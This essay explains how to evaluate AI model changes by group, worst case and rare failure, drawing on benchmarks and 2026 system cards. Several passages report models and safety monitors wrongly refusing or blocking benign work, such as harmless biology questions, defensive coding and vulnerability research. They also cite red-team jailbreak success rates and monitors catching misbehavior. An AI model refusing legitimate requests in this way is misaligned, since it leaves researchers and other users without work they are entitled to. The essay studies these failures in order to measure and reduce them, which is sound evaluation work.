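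Results broken down by group can threaten privacy when a group is small. If a company's dashboard showed that all four of its Korean-speaking employees had discussed self-harm with a chatbot, their colleagues would know who they were. A developer can still list such a group, explain that it was too small for its results to be published, and use volunteers or invented profiles to test how the system works for that group.

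### Worst answers and worst tasks in published research

In medicine, the worst answer can matter more than the average one, because a patient may see only one answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, grades answers against criteria written by physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), frontier models doubled their average scores within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower than the average.

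Noise in the grader's scores can cause part of a fall like this. If ten answers were equally good but the grader's scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest would still be about 8 points below the mean. The size of the fall also depends on the number of runs and the temperature. A worst-of-10 score is therefore comparable only with another worst-of-10 score from the same grader and settings.

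An average can also hide weaker results on the most dangerous questions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 2,069 clinical questions in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*. The models scored 57.2% on average, but their performance was 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes the top-scoring model, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison between models before anyone relies on it.

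Breaking scores down by task can reveal differences that cancel out in the mean. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often adversarial prompts drew harmful answers from 26 models. Two of them had similar overall rates:

| Model | All safety tasks | Self-harm | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 73.9% | 97.1% | 65.7% |
| DeepMath-Zero | 72.3% | 52.9% | 94.3% |

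The percentages are consistent with about 35 prompts per task, so each has a wide confidence interval, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A company building a service for teenagers would have a strong reason to care which of the two it used.

A breakdown of results can also be reassuring. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, gives HealthBench results for seven themes. Its larger model scored 74.0 overall and only 60.7 on tasks involving health data, but it scored highest on emergency referrals, at 81.7.

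### What companies break down in system cards

When AI companies release major models, they publish system cards, which are long documents about a model's tests and safeguards. The 2026 cards contain many results for particular topics but much less information about particular users.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last answer in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and labeled the results for policy violations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts about as much disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5, but more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of turns, up from 0.05%) and fewer disallowed mental health responses (0.02%, down from 0.03%). OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, which is reasonable for deciding what to investigate but weak support for a conclusion. The rates are per turn, so they don't show whether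 the failures reach many people once or a few people repeatedly.

The same card reports only mean scores for HealthBench, although worst-case results were one of the benchmark's main lessons. Sol's score is about half a point above GPT-5.5's after an adjustment that penalizes long answers, but 2.8 points below it without the adjustment. OpenAI does report a worst-case measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It measures how well the model resists them as attackers get more attempts.

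The card's test of bias between users compares answers to people with typically male and typically female names, using more than 600 prompts chosen because they tend to bring out stereotypes. The test does compare users, but on only one trait, their name, and the published score is again an average over prompts.

On refusals, OpenAI does publish results for one exposed group, people with harmless questions about advanced biology:

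| Model | Severe biology requests handled safely | Benign biology requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, safety improved while the share of benign requests refused doubled. If these requests were 1% of traffic, the rise would have added only 0.15 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. The table covers the model's own refusals, not those of the separate monitors that can block its answers. OpenAI reports that these monitors catch 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of cybersecurity examples, but the table has no column for the harmless work they block.

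The main refusal figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 pool many groups. The tests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, or 112 combinations. On claude.ai, the model wrongly refused 0.34% of benign prompts. If the combinations were equally large and all the wrong refusals were in one of them, such as Hindi questions about drugs, the refusal rate there would be 38%. Nothing suggests that the refusals are this concentrated, but the pooled figure would be the same if they were.

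The card's text gives more detail on harmful requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal substances. If the 16 areas are the same size, the harmless rate in that area must have fallen by at least 13 points. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had the same weakness. *Section 8*, an outside summary of that model's card, reports that its overall harmless rate was only 1.4 points below its predecessor's, but that its failure rate on illegal substances rose from under 5% to over 25%.

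Results also depend on the product. Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 99.53% with the standing instructions used on claude.ai, so people who reach the model through another company's software may get a less safe version. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed much like earlier models overall but worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Changes to the claude.ai instructions largely fixed this, but they don't automatically reach API customers.

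Anthropic has also reported side effects of safety measures on particular kinds of work. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that in Claude Code the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more benign ones. For Fable 5.1, the company compares how often safeguards block defensive coding and the search for vulnerabilities in source code. They block defensive coding less often than they did for Fable 5, but more often than for Opus 5. This is close to what a reader needs because it compares block rates for a legitimate task across versions.

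It still leaves out how the blocks are distributed among users. Anthropic designed the safeguards to block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so mistaken blocks probably mostly affect people who work in those fields. A count of blocked sessions per user would show whether the same people are blocked repeatedly.

### When a test finds no failures

A result of zero failures needs to be reported with an upper limit on the true failure rate. By the rule of three, if n independent answers include no failures, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because a model that fails with probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 300 safe answers show that the rate is probably below 1%, but it takes 300,000 safe answers to show that it is probably below 1 in 100,000.

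The rule is easy to misuse. If the 300 answers are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, it is safer to set n to 30, which gives a limit of 10%. If a developer tests five groups and wants all five limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, it should use 4.6/n for each group. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 wrongly refused 0% of benign prompts on the API, but gave no uncertainty interval. If the test had, say, 3,000 prompts, the true overall rate would probably be below 0.1%. But each of the 112 combinations of topic and language would have only about 27 prompts, so the true rate for any one of them could be as high as about 11%.

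Software can also give misleading intervals when failures are rare. A bootstrap resamples the observed results, so if there were no failures, every resample has none and the interval has zero width. OpenAI noticed a related problem in a test of how well a monitor detects misbehavior. Some results were based on two to five cases, and when the monitor caught none of them, the error bars could be misleadingly small. OpenAI says it will improve how it reports such results.

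### Forecasting rare failures

A test of a few thousand requests can miss failures that occur when a model serves billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures using each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to the prompt shows the unwanted behavior. A developer can estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence.

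The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a set tends to rise predictably as the set grows. In their method, the logarithm of that probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of 1,000 test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have at least 1%:

| Number of prompts | Expected highest elicitation probability | As a power of 10 |
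|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | −3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −2 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | −1.33 |
| 100,000 | 13% | −0.89 |

The exponent shrinks by a third at each step. The first two rows come from the test, and the last two are forecasts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities.

One test of the method used large sets of generated prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous kind of mistake, and a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts did so 72% of the time.

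A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten is rough, but a developer can still use it to see that a failure is likely after release, even though the test found none. Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. If the test contains no prompts in Korean, extrapolating from it will not reveal a failure that occurs only in Korean. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and the researchers checked them only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. To evaluate an intervention, a developer could make separate forecasts for the old and new versions, and for each exposed group.

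### A one-page report

The service with five kinds of traffic, where an intervention left the average unchanged but damaged argument and poetry, can serve as an example. Suppose the intervention was compression, and the company tested it on 5,600 English requests. It scored code with automatic tests, factual answers against a key, and the three kinds of writing with experts. Before the test, it consulted users and set 2 points out of 100 as the largest loss it would ignore in any group. Its report might contain this table:

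| Group | Share of traffic | Prompts | Change in mean score (95% interval) | Reliably better / worse, out of 100 prompts | Mean of worst tenth, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 1,600 | +0.3 (−0.7 to +1.3) | 3 / 2 | 41 / 41 |
| Factual questions | 40% | 1,600 | +0.1 (−0.9 to +1.1) | 2 / 2 | 48 / 47 |
| Practical writing | 18% | 1,600 | 0.0 (−1.0 to +1.0) | 2 / 3 | 55 / 55 |
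| Argument | 1% | 400 | −6.0 (−8.0 to −4.0) | 2 / 15 | 44 / 29 |
| Poetry | 1% | 400 | −10.0 (−12.0 to −8.0) | 1 / 24 | 40 / 18 |
| All, weighted by traffic | 100% | 5,600 | 0.0 (−0.6 to +0.6) | | |

The last two columns come from 100 prompts per group that each version answered 50 times. The rest of the page would cover safety and users:

- The model refused 96.1% of 2,000 harmful requests before compression and 95.8% after it, a change of −0.3 points (−1.2 to +0.6).
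- None of 3,000 attempts to get instructions for a weapon succeeded, so the success rate for attempts like these is probably below 0.1%.
- Among 10,000 users kept on each version for four weeks, 1.1% gave the old version five or more thumbs-down ratings, and 1.2% gave the new one that many. The difference is +0.1 points (−0.2 to +0.4).

It would end with the claim:

> Compression lowers scores by at most 2 points for coding, factual questions and practical writing in English. It lowers them by 4 to 8 points for argument and 8 to 12 for poetry, so those requests will stay on the original model. The company has not tested other languages, conversations of more than 20 messages, or people in a mental health crisis.

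Companies may object to the cost. Experts would have to compare 2,400 pairs of answers, which would cost $18,000 for one expert opinion on each pair at the $7.50 per comparison that Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid. That is little for a large AI company but a lot for a small one, which could test fewer groups and name the others in the last sentence of the claim.

A manager may also struggle to decide from a page of numbers whether to release the model. The company can write the decision rule in advance, for example to release the new version only for groups whose whole interval lies above −2. It can also combine the results into one score that gives more weight to serious harm. Wang, Tang and colleagues weight clinical scenarios from 1 to 5 by severity, so a fatal drug interaction counts for more than a routine question. The weights are value judgments, but readers can see them and disagree.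 The report should still show the group results beside the score, because a weighted mean can also hide a small group's results.

Publishing group scores also gives a company a reason to train for those groups. *StabilityBench* (2026) cautions that GPT-5's higher results on HealthBench may partly reflect OpenAI's past focus on its own benchmark. To make this harder, a company can keep its published list fixed, so that no group is dropped after a bad result, and let an outside reviewer add a few groups without telling the company before the test.

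### Limiting harm during release

A company can give the new version to a small share of users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a fault can reach, but it is a poor way to find harm in a rare task. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, 1% of them for poems, and releases the new version to 1% of users. Those users will send about 100 requests for poems a day, and if they rate 1% of answers, the company will get about one poetry rating a day. Collecting the 350 ratings needed to detect a ten-point loss would take almost a year. The company could collect them much faster by inviting poets to join the first stage.

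An opt-out protects only people who notice the harm. When OpenAI's cyber safeguards block a prompt, for example, the user can retry it on a less capable model, though the answer may be worse. OpenAI also offers vetted researchers fuller access, but its biology program admits organizations, so a student with legitimate questions who works alone would not qualify. Neither option would help someone who gets a duller poem and doesn't know a better one was possible.

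Opt-outs can also distort later measurements. If everyone who dislikes the new version leaves it, its average rating among those who remain will rise. The company should keep comparing users by the version it originally assigned to them, including those who switched.

Turning an intervention off for exposed tasks protects people without requiring them to notice anything. In the example, keeping argument and poetry on the original model would affect only 2% of traffic, so the company would keep most of the savings from compression. A company may not be able to turn off a watermark where the law requires one, as the EU's AI Act now does.

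The software that recognizes these requests will make mistakes. If it misses one poem in ten, poetry's average loss falls from 10 points to 1, which is within the company's margin, but the people whose poems it misses still lose the full 10. If it mostly misses poems in one form or dialect, the same users will lose out repeatedly. The company should test the combined system before release and publish the miss rate for each kind of poem.
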